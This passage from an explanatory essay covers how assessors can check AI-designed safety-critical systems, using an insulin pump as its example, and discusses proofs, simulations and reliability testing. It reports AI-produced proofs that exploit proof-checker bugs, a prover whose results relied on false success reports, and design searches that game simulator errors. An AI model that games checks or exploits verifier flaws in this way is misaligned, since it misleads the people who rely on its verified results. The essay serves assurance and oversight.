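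The pump could have a similar mismatch. Suppose a doctor lowers the cap from 3 units to 2 when the pump has already delivered 3 that hour. The program calculates the remaining allowance as 2 − 3. Lean's whole-number subtraction never goes below zero, so the result is 0 and the pump correctly delivers nothing more. In C, the same subtraction on a common whole-number type wraps around to 4,294,967,295, and the pump delivers any dose it is asked for. A proof about the Lean version would be valid, but a wearer whose pump ran the C version would have no effective cap.

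A verified compiler such as CompCert helps with the step from C to machine instructions. It wouldn't catch this error, which occurs between Lean and C, so the company has to prove the theorem about the C code itself or generate the C code in a way that preserves the arithmetic.

When the proof does cover the code that runs, the results can be impressive. Lean (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved it correct. The main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file restores the original, though on its own this would also be true of a program that compressed nothing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a later test in which a Claude agent attacked the program with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code.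 It did find one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean proof about running code relies on, and it also managed to crash the part of the program that opens archives, which nobody had verified.

The trusted base also includes the machine that runs the checker. In August 2026, Lean fixed a fault in its runtime that could corrupt memory on computers with at least 18 gigabytes free, and that someone could have exploited to produce a false proof. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected. Running a second checker on another computer can therefore guard against faults outside the kernel as well as mistakes in it, but not against a flipped bit inside the pump.

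### The false disproof of July 2026

Proof checkers are also programs, and AI models have become good at finding bugs in them. People using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven in Rocq, the proof assistant used to verify the original CompCert. In March 2026, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, argued for checking proofs with several independently written checkers. A false proof would then have to pass every checker, and separate programmers are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. The Collatz case tested that argument four months later.

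According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

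The disproof was wrong. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian, excerpts the Lean team's account of what happened. Lean's kernel did not check one expression inside a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check it, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and wrongly allowed the expression because of an unrelated bug, a failure to check a name.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it. The Lean team had a fix ready within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. Another user had already reported the Nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean report, so an up-to-date Nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the Nanoda report.

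De Moura's argument still held, since the disproof needed two separate bugs and one of them was already fixed. But a third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel, because its programmers had carried over that part of the official design. People who apply the argument by counting checkers could therefore overestimate their protection when one checker is partly a copy of another.

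Another case followed within a month. Lean's release notes for 21 August 2026 describe a bug in how the kernel decides whether an expression is a proposition, the kind of statement a proof can establish. As a result, the kernel accepted a false proof, and so did Nanoda. The Lean team believes that lean4lean did not have this bug. If so, an assessor who ran current versions of all three checkers would have caught both false proofs, but one who used only the official kernel and Nanoda would have missed the August one.

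DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, blame the Collatz failure on "shared architectural blind spots" in Lean and Nanoda. That is wrong about July, when the two bugs were unrelated, but it fairly describes August. They also argue that readers of a machine-checked proof must trust the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system. They are right about most of these, but a checked proof removes the need to trust the model's reasoning.

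Their larger complaint is that a proof nobody can read gives mathematicians no understanding. This matters less for the pump, because the dose cap protects the wearer even if nobody understands the proof. The assessor still has to understand the statement being proved, and why the checkers' acceptance of the proof is good evidence for it.

Exploiting bugs like these takes unusual code. The Collatz bug could be reached only through metaprogramming, in which a file changes how Lean itself operates. Lean's release notes for 22 July 2026 describe a kernel bug, found by Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol, that also required metaprogramming. The five-step argument for the dose cap doesn't need metaprogramming, so an assessor who finds it in the pump's proof should send the proof back and ask for one without it.

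A person can submit such a proof without malicious intent. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an older bug in Lean that let one of its commands report success even when the kernel had not properly checked any theorem. At least three proofs credited to the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on that bug. Training that rewards a model whenever Lean reports success also rewards it for exploiting bugs like this one.

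### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro hope to extend this method far beyond dose caps. They propose that society should require even an inscrutable AI to prove that its recommended actions are safe, and that critical hardware should not run any program without such a proof. A machine that makes DNA, for example, would not operate until it had received a proof of safety. They argue that an AI, however intelligent, can't prove something false or do what is provably impossible. They want people to keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. Because neural networks are too messy to verify, they expect the powerful programs people eventually deploy to be ordinary code written by AI.

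Intelligence doesn't make a false theorem provable, but the proof-checker bugs of 2026 show that an AI may be able to get one accepted. An argument for trusting machine-checked proofs has to rule that out too. Better checkers can probably make such cases very rare.

Andrew Dickson's objections are harder to answer with better software. A proof about a physical system is about a mathematical model of it, and the model may be wrong. Proving that a piece of DNA is harmless would require a model of what it does inside a human body, and biology is too complicated for anyone to write one precisely enough. Nobody can measure a particular body's state precisely enough either. And since physical things change, people would have to keep inspecting a device to check that it still matched the model.

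Defenders of provable safety reply that a useful guarantee doesn't need a perfect model. Engineers can design a bridge without tracking every atom, by using cautious limits on the strength of the steel and the weight of the traffic and leaving a margin. A proof can do the same, as long as the limits are stated openly so that other people can test them.

The pump shows how much this reply can achieve. Suppose measurements indicate that the valve never releases more than 10% above the dose the software commands. With a software cap of 3 units, up to 3.3 could reach the wearer in an hour. Lowering the cap to 2.7 keeps the real amount below 3, and a checker can verify this from the 10% limit. The assessor can concentrate on that one physical limit, without anyone having to explain how the branching channel works.

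The limit still has to hold for the pump's whole life, and nobody can predict how the channel will wear. If the channel cracks and releases twice the commanded dose, the proof remains valid but no longer applies to the pump. Dickson's objection therefore holds against any claim to have proved the pump safe, but the proof can still rule out one way the pump could kill people.

### A procedure for the assessor

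Formal proofs need auditing like any other safety evidence. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, Adams argued for independent audits well before models were writing such proofs, because formalization can itself contain errors and the field had no accepted process for finding them. An audit of the proof for the pump's dose cap could go as follows.

1. **Write the statement where the model can't change it.** Lean's manual recommends this for high-risk cases, and now includes "unaligned AI" among them. Lean's earlier advice mentioned only proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards.

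2. **Have people read the statement and every definition it uses.** This is much less work than reading the proof. A programmer should explain each line to a doctor and an engineer, who can ask what counts as "delivered" and what happens when the clock resets. They should also confirm that at least one realistic day of doses satisfies all the conditions, and that the theorem fails when someone removes the cap from the software.

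3. **Compare the model's proof with the trusted statement.** Lean's tool for this is called comparator. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a successful run guarantees that the proof establishes the original statement, uses only permitted axioms and satisfies the kernel. The guarantee assumes that the kernel is correct and that the proof doesn't escape from the isolated environment in which comparator runs it.

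4. **Read the list of axioms.** Ordinary Lean proofs rely on up to three standard ones. An assessor should reject any other axiom unless somebody can justify it, including one that relies on the compiler.

5. **Run several checkers, all in their current versions.** Comparator alone isn't enough, because Lean's release notes confirm that some kernel bugs affect it too unless people also use external checkers. The company should add Nanoda and lean4lean, and keep the proof so that it can repeat the check whenever someone reports a new bug. If a checker can't process the proof, that doesn't count as a pass.

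6. **Confirm that the pump runs the software in the proof.** The company needs to show how it got from the verified code to the machine instructions in the device, and repeat the proof whenever it updates the software.

7. **List what the proof assumes about the physical world.** For the pump, this includes a clock that never resets, memory that keeps the correct cap, and a valve that stays within 10% of the commanded dose. The company should name the person responsible for each assumption and the calculation or test that will support it.

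## Checking a physical design by calculation and expert review

The proof of the pump's dose cap assumes that the valve never delivers more than 10% above the dose the software commands. No proof checker can confirm this, because it depends on the metal, the insulin and ten years of wear. To check a physical design, engineers recompute its behaviour with tools the designer didn't choose and compare the results with limits from published codes. They then question the designer until every point is closed, meaning answered with evidence.

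The engineer can start recomputing by hand. Insulin moves slowly through a narrow channel, and at a fixed pressure the flow rises with the fourth power of the channel's width. Suppose wear makes every branch of the valve's channel 2.4% wider. The flow then rises by about 10% (1.024⁴ ≈ 1.10), which uses up the proof's whole margin. In a channel a tenth of a millimetre wide, 2.4% is 2.4 thousandths of a millimetre. The engineer can calculate this without knowing why the valve works, because widening all the branches in proportion lowers the resistance of each by the same factor, however they connect.

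The company then has to show that ten years of insulin won't widen the channel by that much. Measurements of wear on the same metal would help show this, but the model's assurance that the metal is durable would not.

Calculating stresses requires a computer. *Finite-element analysis* divides a part into small pieces and solves the equations for all of them together. The answer depends on the size of the pieces, so engineers repeat the calculation with smaller ones until it stops changing. If the stress at an inner corner of the channel comes out at 200 megapascals, then 260, then 330, it hasn't settled, and three results below a design code's limit of 350 are little evidence that the true stress is below it too. If the drawing shows a perfectly sharp corner, the calculated stress will normally keep rising however small the pieces get. Tan set the test for whether the results had settled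 before running the wing-spar calculations, so favourable stresses were referred to an engineer instead of being accepted.

### A wind-turbine foundation designed by AI

The floating foundation in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* went through much of this procedure. In the system that designed it, the AI Engineer, a language model runs the process and conventional engineering programs calculate the physics. The design loop works like this:

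1. The language model turns the owner's wishes, the sea conditions and the classification society's rules into a structured specification.
2. Starting from a published reference platform, one program repeatedly removes steel where the stress is low and restores some where it is high, which gives the general layout.
3. A scaling step enlarges the platform for a 20-megawatt turbine. It keeps the heights and stretches the widths, at first by the square root of the increase in power, so four times the power means twice the width.
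4. Another program adjusts the diameter and thickness of the steel tubes over 100 rounds to make the platform as light as possible within set limits.
5. A program called Zwind simulates wind, waves, moorings and turbine controls together.

The limits in step 4 come from design codes. In operation, the platform may tilt by 5 degrees on average and 10 at most. No tube may carry more than its permitted load. The structure's natural frequency must differ from the frequencies at which the rotor turns and the blades pass, and fatigue damage over 25 years must stay below a third of the level at which failure is predicted.

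When a calculation crashes or breaks a limit, the language model picks a correction from a fixed set and repeats the step. If a calculation won't settle, one available correction is to relax its tolerance, which means accepting a less exact answer. That may be harmless, but a reviewer should look up every case in the log.

The final design uses 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for TuQiang, a foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. This saves 8.1%, or about 450 tonnes. The reported cost per kilowatt is also 8.1% lower, but this is probably not a separate finding. Multiplying TuQiang's cost of ¥19,800 by the ratio of the two steel figures gives ¥18,197, exactly the cost reported for the AI's design. TuQiang's chief scientist and its foundation's chief engineer are co-authors of the paper, so the team had good data on the baseline,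 but the comparison isn't independent.

A lighter foundation isn't necessarily better, because a program that minimises steel removes any that isn't needed to meet the limits. Some of TuQiang's extra steel may be there for dangers that the simulation leaves out. The team acknowledges that it can't resolve breaking waves and slamming in detail without wave-tank tests or simulations that need vast computing power, and that it would need a full-scale prototype to support claims about surviving typhoons.

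### What the automated reviewer predicts

The AI Engineer also contains an Automated Reviewer, which determines when the search stops. It scores each candidate from 0 to 100 on capacity, steel per megawatt, unit cost, ease of construction and fatigue life. The team calibrated the scores on 11 real floating wind projects. A candidate passes with a weighted total of at least 85 and no single score below 60. The reviewer runs no simulations of its own and takes two to five minutes per candidate.

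Steel and cost make up 55% of the reviewer's total score and fatigue life only 15%, so the score mostly measures whether a design is economical. A design that scored 60 for fatigue life and 90 for everything else would pass with 85.5. The reviewer isn't the only protection, because the limits on strength and fatigue apply earlier in the loop.

The team submitted its highest-scoring candidate, which had 91 points, to the China Classification Society (CCS). When CCS granted approval in principle, the team concluded that the threshold of 85 was "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment". The evidence doesn't support this. A single submission could succeed even if CCS would approve only 5% of designs above the threshold. The team submitted no design from below the threshold, so nobody knows whether CCS would have refused one. The team also revised the design during the review,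 so the version CCS approved wasn't exactly the one that had scored 91.

The threshold is a poor match for the claim. It corresponds to the 90th percentile of reference projects that had passed regulatory review, so roughly nine in ten approved projects would fail it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a regulator would refuse a design.

The team's other evidence is a rank correlation of 0.717 between the Automated Reviewer's scores and the team's own scores for the same projects. The team based its scores on published rules and did not take them from CCS. A correlation of 1 means that both sets of scores put the projects in the same order, and 0 means no relation. The comparison probably used nine projects, because the paper reports close agreement for 89% of them, which fits 8 out of 9 but is impossible with 11, and nine projects can give a correlation of 0.717. With so few projects,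 the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

The reviewer may still be useful for choosing which candidate to submit. The team also wants it to judge thousands of new candidates without outside approval for each. That would be risky, since a search for high scores can find designs unlike any of the 11 reference projects.

### Three rounds of questions

The review by CCS is much better evidence about the foundation. The team sent stability calculations, strength and motion analyses, structural drawings and a mooring design, and an expert panel replied with three rounds of formal questions. The first round covered the reasons for the overall design and whether the platform would float stably. The second covered strength and fatigue under combined loads, and compliance with the codes. The third covered the moorings and extreme weather, including how forces pass through the key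 components. The team answered with further analyses and design changes until the panel had closed every item.

The panel could have asked a human designer the same questions. However, the paper doesn't report that CCS ran its own simulations. If CCS relied on the team's calculations, the review included the limits and the questions but not an independent recalculation.

Approval in principle also covers only the concept. Lloyd's Register's *Approval in Principle* warns that such approval doesn't guarantee regulatory approval, or that the design can meet any code. *Your Partner for Innovative & Novel Design*, a 2023 brochure from Bureau Veritas, another classification society, says a review at this stage needs to analyze only extreme loads. A fuller assessment also covers accidents, fatigue and everyday service.

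CCS seems to ask for more than that minimum, since its panel examined fatigue. OE Digital's *Approval Granted for Floating Wind Platform That Includes Fish Farm* reports that CCS confirmed another floating wind foundation's design met the main Chinese and foreign specifications. But the AI Engineer doesn't yet produce weld plans, inspection schedules or lifting plans for the shipyard. Fatigue cracks in steel structures often start at welds, so the panel couldn't review much of what will determine how long the foundation lasts. A similar approval for the pump would justify paying for a detailed design, but not implanting the pump.

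### Wireless chips that nobody can explain

The CCS panel could at least ask why the foundation had its shape, but nobody could have answered that question about the wireless chip designs that researchers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published in December 2024. Lead researcher Kaushik Sengupta said in Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025), "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

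Engineers usually start such a chip from a known arrangement of parts and tune its dimensions, as the abstract of the group's earlier paper, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, explains. *Inverse design* starts from the behaviour that the engineer wants and searches for a shape that produces it. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes the steps:

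1. The researchers divided a tiny area of chip into a grid, from 10 by 10 to 25 by 25 pixels, so that each design was a black-and-white image.
2. They simulated many such images with conventional software and trained neural networks to predict the results, such as how much of a signal each design reflects or passes on.
3. They generated 4,000 random images, had a network predict how each would behave, and kept those closest to the target.
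4. They altered the survivors at random to make 4,000 new images, and repeated the selection.
5. They manufactured a few of the winners and measured them.

A 25-by-25 grid allows 2^625 images, or about 10^188, which is too many to try them all. The networks sped up the search enough that the method designed a structure 300 micrometres wide in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

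Simulation and measurement substituted for an explanation of how the designs worked. The networks were trained on simulations, and the finished chips performed much as the networks had predicted. Sengupta warned that the AI also produces faulty arrangements that people have to correct, but an engineer can find many of these without understanding the good ones.

A more recent project does not use neural networks. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a program at the University of Southern California that adds or removes one pixel of metal at a time, on up to seven layers. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change if performance improves. Tower Semiconductor has manufactured the chips. Anyone can follow this procedure, but its inventor, Vinay Chenna, cannot explain why the shapes work either.

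The lack of an explanation did little harm in these projects because a laboratory can measure whether the chip does its job. An instrument sends in signals across the whole frequency band and records what comes out, which is almost exactly what the specification covers. A failed prototype also does little harm, because it can be thrown away. But if the chip goes into a car's collision radar, a fault that appears only in the cold or after five years could kill someone.

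Measuring the pump valve's flow wouldn't show whether the valve will still work in its ninth year. An inspector still couldn't tell whether a slightly too round corner is harmless or dangerous, and nobody would know how the valve responds to conditions that weren't measured, such as an air bubble in a side branch. The chips presumably have similar unknowns, but they are laboratory prototypes, so nobody's life depends on them.

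### How a search exploits its simulator

Even small, random errors in a simulator can hide a flaw in the pump's valve, and the best result becomes less reliable as the search tries more designs. Suppose the model tries 1,000 valves, all of which would really deliver 5% too much insulin, and the simulator's estimates are typically off by one percentage point in either direction. The best-looking valve will show an excess of only about 1.8%, because the search picks the valve whose excess the simulator underestimates most. With ten valves, the best would show about 3.5%.

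Errors can also be systematic, and a search can then favour designs that the calculation wrongly rates as good. This danger is greatest with a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model that imitates a slower simulator, like the networks in the Princeton project. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) shows that a design can miss its target by no more than the miss the surrogate predicts plus the surrogate's error on that design. This reassures only someone who knows that error, which is hardest to know for an unusual design.

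Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, describe a case where the physics simulator was at fault. They wanted three-dimensional arrangements of solar panels that would collect more sunlight over a day than a flat panel. A language model wrote programs that generated shapes, the simulator scored the shapes by tracing rays of sunlight, and the model revised the best programs.

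The first search found designs about four times as good as the flat panel. Some of their panels hung unsupported in mid-air, which let light pass underneath. A coding agent identified the problem and proposed a check that starts from the panels touching the ground and follows shared corners to other panels. Any panel it can't reach counts as floating.

The next search found high-scoring designs with slivers less than a millimetre wide and panels stacked almost on top of one another. The simulator checked for obstacles with limited numerical precision, so it missed some of these surfaces and let rays pass through solid panels. Several panels could then collect the same light. The team changed the rules again. In the end, the best design collected about 2.3 times as much energy as the flat panel, and 2.9% more than a human-designed open cube with the same area of panels.

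A human expert worked with the coding agent to separate real improvements from violations of physics. A floating panel is obviously impossible, but the slivers, which appeared only after the first patch, required closer inspection. Brenner and colleagues report no further exploits, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the patched simulator has none. The pump's branching channel could contain a similar exploit, such as a bend where the simulator miscalculates the pressure, and it wouldn't stand out because the rest of the valve looks just as strange.

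Researchers have known for decades that an automated design process can exploit errors in a simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could swim, and got creatures that exploited errors in how the simulator calculated motion. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, the agent writes short files of dimensions, and separate software builds, simulates and scores the part. The agent therefore can't edit its score, but it can still find a shape that the simulation gets wrong.

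### A second solver and a prototype

A second simulator helps because its errors are probably different. If the pump company recalculated its luckiest valve with an unrelated, equally accurate simulator, it would get an excess of around 5% instead of 1.8% and know that something was wrong.

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such gaps can be. A fast surrogate for aircraft wing sections had average drag errors of 0.37% in smooth flow and 2% in stalled flow, compared with a more detailed solver. In a search for the shape with the most lift for its drag, the surrogate's lift-to-drag ratio was off by about 9% for the best design and by up to 18% for some other shapes along the way. Part of the increase comes from dividing one imperfect number by another, but the surrogate was also least reliable in the region the search had reached. In a car-design task, every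 search method produced cars with very low reported drag and unrealistically drooping rear ends.

Careful training doesn't necessarily prevent this. *EngiBench* (2025) used groups of surrogates to design electronic power circuits, partly to average out individual surrogates' errors. In a circuit simulator, the designs predicted to be best still performed very differently from the predictions.

A second solver is much less useful as a check if it makes the same simplifications as the first. *OC6 Phase Ib* reports that the standard engineering tools for floating wind platforms consistently underpredicted how strongly semisubmersible platforms respond to slow wave forces, which led to substantial errors in the structural loads. The AI-designed foundation is also a semisubmersible. The study didn't test Zwind, so it doesn't show whether Zwind has this fault. If it does, a reviewer who reran the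 design with another standard tool could get the same wrong answer. The researchers investigated the error with far more detailed simulations of the water and experiments in a wave tank.

Testing a physical prototype avoids simulation errors such as sunlight passing through solid panels. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026), which describes another method for designing wireless circuits, states that its simulated results are not enough to validate a design for manufacture or safety-critical use. It calls for expert review, manufacturing checks and physical validation.

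The pump company should build valves before it settles the design, and measure them first where the two simulators disagree most. It should make them in several batches, because a single prototype may work for reasons that nobody intended, as Thompson's evolved circuit did. If a new valve matches the calculations at every pressure, the company has more reason to trust the simulator's other predictions about the flow, but little reason to trust those about wear, which may depend on different physics.

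### Records that make a review traceable

Reviewers can question a design properly only if they can trace each answer to the calculation behind it. The AI Engineer logs every program it runs, every changed setting and every error. It also keeps the simulation input files and a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the CCS panel questioned a result, the team could go back to the step that produced it.

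These logs matter more when a language model controls the process, because its choices can vary between runs. Repeating the whole process might produce a different foundation, so the paper recommends several runs with fixed versions of all the tools. Its main results mostly come from single runs.

Tan proposes a record for each unit of engineering work. It states the requirement, the approved version of the rule used for checking, who or what may accept the result, and what happens if the evidence falls short. For the pump's valve, a reviewer would need at least the following:

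| Record | What a reviewer can find out from it |
|---|---|
| The limit for each calculation, dated before the run | Whether somebody moved the limit after seeing the result |
| The drawing's fingerprint, on every report | Whether the report is about the current valve or last month's |
| Input files, software versions and settings | Whether another engineer gets the same answer |
| Failed runs and relaxed tolerances | Whether a pass came from a less exact calculation |
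| The number of valves the model tried, and how it chose one | How much of a good result could be luck |
| Each question, its answer and any change to the design | Which earlier calculations somebody has to repeat |

The last row is easy to neglect. If the company rounds off an inner corner because a reviewer asked about cracking, the flow through the channel changes too, and the old flow calculation no longer applies to the valve.

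Good records don't make a calculation right. A fingerprint shows that a file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was made, but the file may have been wrong from the start, and an engineer who reruns a faulty simulation with the same settings will get the same faulty answer. Somebody therefore has to judge each answer before closing the point. The record should give that person's name and reasons, so that if a valve comes back cracked, the company knows whom to ask and which other decisions relied on the same reasoning.

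## Testing what has been built

A calculation about the pump's valve can be wrong because the simulator is wrong. Once the factory has built some pumps, technicians can avoid that problem by filling them with insulin, running them and counting the failures. They don't need to know why the valve works, so testing suits an opaque design. But even a pump that falls well short of its reliability target almost never fails, so a short test will usually find no failures in either a good pump or a fairly bad one.

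### How many hours it takes

Suppose a pump causes fatal overdoses at a constant rate of r per hour. (Nobody wears the pump on a test bench, so there a failure means any overdose large enough to kill.) The chance of getting through one hour without a failure is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n independent hours is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To rule out a rate with 95% confidence, the testers need a result that would occur only 5% of the time if the rate were that high:

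e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

After n hours without a failure, the testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour. Tan's figure of 299 sound designs to support a rate below 1 in 100 comes from the same rule, applied to designs instead of hours.

For the pump's target of 10^-8 per hour, n is 300 million pump-hours, or about 34,000 pump-years. The company could run 1,000 pumps for 34 years, or 34,000 pumps for one year. A design that exactly met the target would fail three times on average during the test, and would have only a 5% chance of no failures. A design ten times safer than required would still fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

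Aviation's target is stricter. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10^8 to 10^9 flights of about 90 minutes, which gives a target of about 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of running a single copy. Aircraft do achieve such rates, but their makers rely on much more than testing to show beforehand that they will.

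### The 1993 results

Two papers from 1993 explain why cleverer testing doesn't remove the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and they note that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

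Testers usually repair a program when it fails, but reaching the target this way can take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli estimate the time needed by extending the trend in data from an earlier experiment, where removing six bugs cut one program's chance of failing on an input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

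Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and repair improve a program more slowly over time. Frequent faults show up first, so the ones that remain are increasingly rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, so test hours from before the repair are weak evidence about the repaired program. The problem is worse if a model redesigns the whole valve whenever someone reports a leak, because the new design has no test hours.

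They also give a rule of thumb. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about a 50:50 chance of running for another n. A pump that has worked for a year therefore has about even odds of working for another year, which falls far short of showing that it would give a fatal overdose only once every 11,000 years.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but it also states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

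### Starting from earlier evidence

An assessor who already has evidence about the pump may need less testing. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, earlier evidence counts as extra hours without a failure. Suppose the assessor wants even odds that the pump will run for another 100 million hours, and the company has tested eleven pumps for a year without a failure, about 100,000 hours in total. The earlier evidence has to be worth the other 99.9 million hours, so the assessor needs good grounds for being nearly convinced before the test results are counted.

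The designer's record is unlikely to provide those grounds. If a design method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing was known about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe pumps out of ten, the eleventh has an 11 in 12 chance of being safe. Even this estimate assumes that the new pump is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

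How much a test helps also depends on how dangerous the unsafe designs are. Suppose again that 90% of designs like this one are safe. The company runs 340 pumps for a year, about 3 million pump-hours, without a failure. The 3/n rule requires a hundred times as many hours. If the safe designs only just meet the target, 97% of them would pass this test.

| Failure rate of the unsafe designs | Share of unsafe designs that pass | Probability that a design is safe after passing |
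|---|---|---|
| 2 times the target | 94% | 90.3% |
| 10 times the target | 74% | 92.2% |
| 100 times the target | 5% | 99.4% |

A year of testing can therefore expose a terrible pump, but it can't distinguish a mediocre pump from a good one. The result in the last row is as strong as the outside check in the earlier example only if unsafe pumps are about 100 times worse than the target. Nobody knows whether that is true of pumps with branching valves.

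Later Bayesian work draws stronger conclusions from the same hours of testing by starting with the possibility that a system has no dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called *conservative Bayesian inference*. If conventional checks have made an assessor 95% confident that there are no such faults, then n hours without a failure make it likely that the system will run for another 10n hours without one. Engineers can then expand the system's use in stages. Ten thousand hours of testing might justify a first year of limited use totalling 100,000 hours, and experience from that year would help justify the next.

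Most of the assessor's confidence still comes from the 95% confidence they had before the test. In the worst case, where any faults have whatever failure rate would most mislead the assessor, the chance of running for the next 10n hours without failure is about 96%. Testing helps more over the next n hours, where the chance is nearly 99%.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that systems containing AI qualify for this method, because the 95% has to rest on reasons that people can state and check. The pump contains no AI, but its valve has the same problem. A proof and a careful review could support high confidence in the dosing software, but nobody can give a reason to expect the branching channel to have no fatal faults, so the assessor has no 95% to start from.

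### Conditions that the tests leave out

The 3/n rule assumes that the test hours resemble the hours of real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another. Suppose the valve sticks only when the wearer has a fever, fever accounts for 1% of all hours, and the pump kills once in every 100,000 fever hours. Its overall rate is 10^-7 per hour, ten times the target. If the company tests every pump at 37 °C, it could collect 300 million hours without a failure and wrongly conclude that the rate is below 10^-8.

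When a design is opaque, nobody knows which conditions matter, so the list of tests is partly a guess. The most important condition could be one that doesn't affect other valves, such as the angle at which the wearer sleeps.

The rule also treats all hours as interchangeable. If the company ran 417,000 pumps for 30 days each, it would collect 300 million hours, but no pump would reach the clock reset at 49.7 days. Testing 34,000 pumps for a year would provide no direct evidence about cracks in the ninth year. The safety claim applies to each year of the pump's life separately, so verifying it by testing alone would require running 34,000 pumps for the full ten years.

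Finally, passing the tests is much weaker evidence of safety if the designer has tuned the design to pass them. This can happen without dishonesty. If a model produces 100 unsafe valves and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass, and a company that submits only those five will have a passing report for each. A model that sees the results and revises its design can arrive at an unsafe valve that passes much faster. The valve could then perform best at the pressures on the test schedule, much as some of Urania's detectors did at the frequencies used for scoring.

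### One input in a trillion

Suppose the dosing software gives a fatal dose when the battery voltage dips, the sensor drops a reading, and the wearer requests a meal dose, all in the same second. If each happens in one second out of 10,000, independently of the others, all three coincide in one second out of a trillion.

The company tests the software on a billion random seconds. The expected number of failures is a billion divided by a trillion, or 0.001, so the tests have a 99.9% chance of missing the fault. The company would need 3 trillion tests for a 95% chance of catching it. In use, 100,000 pumps would together run for about 3.2 trillion seconds a year, so the fault would kill about three people annually, a third of the nine deaths allowed by the pump's target.

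The real rate could also be much higher, because the three events may not be independent. Delivering a meal dose might cause a dip in battery voltage, which might cause the sensor to drop its reading. Random tests that generate each event separately would then produce the dangerous combination far less often than it occurs in a real pump.

A thousand fast computers, each running the software a thousand times faster than a pump does, would get through 3 trillion seconds of operation in about five weeks. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers can measure very low failure rates this way in slow systems, but not in something like flight control, which processes at least ten inputs a second and often uses the computer's full capacity. The pump is slow enough to test this way. Testing also requires a way to tell whether each output is correct, and for the pump a short program can check every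 output against the dose cap.

This would still leave a good deal untested. If every simulated run started with a fresh clock and lasted a day, none would reach the clock reset either. The simulated wearers might also eat, sleep and fall ill more predictably than real ones, and simulated dosing would not test the physical valve.

### Making failures more likely

Testers can trigger a rare combination deliberately instead of waiting for it to occur by chance. A tester who suspected the battery, the sensor and the meal dose could trigger all three at once and find the fault on the first try. One who suspected only the battery and the sensor could trigger those two and vary the rest at random, which would take about 10,000 tries on average, still far fewer than a trillion.

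Such a search does not measure a failure rate, because the testers chose the conditions. If they find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how well they search. The assessor can measure their skill by planting faults in a copy of the software beforehand. If the testers find 19 of 20 planted faults, they have probably found most real ones of the same kinds. That score is weaker evidence about kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

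Engineers can run *stress tests* on physical parts, applying conditions harsher than real use. A valve that survives twice the normal pressure will probably survive the normal pressure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning relies on continuity, meaning that a little more stress makes failure a little more likely. Software often lacks this continuity, so a program can handle a very large number correctly and fail on an ordinary one. The reasoning is more plausible for the branching valve because it is a physical object, but it might not hold everywhere. Low pressure could be more dangerous than high pressure if it lets insulin settle in a side branch.

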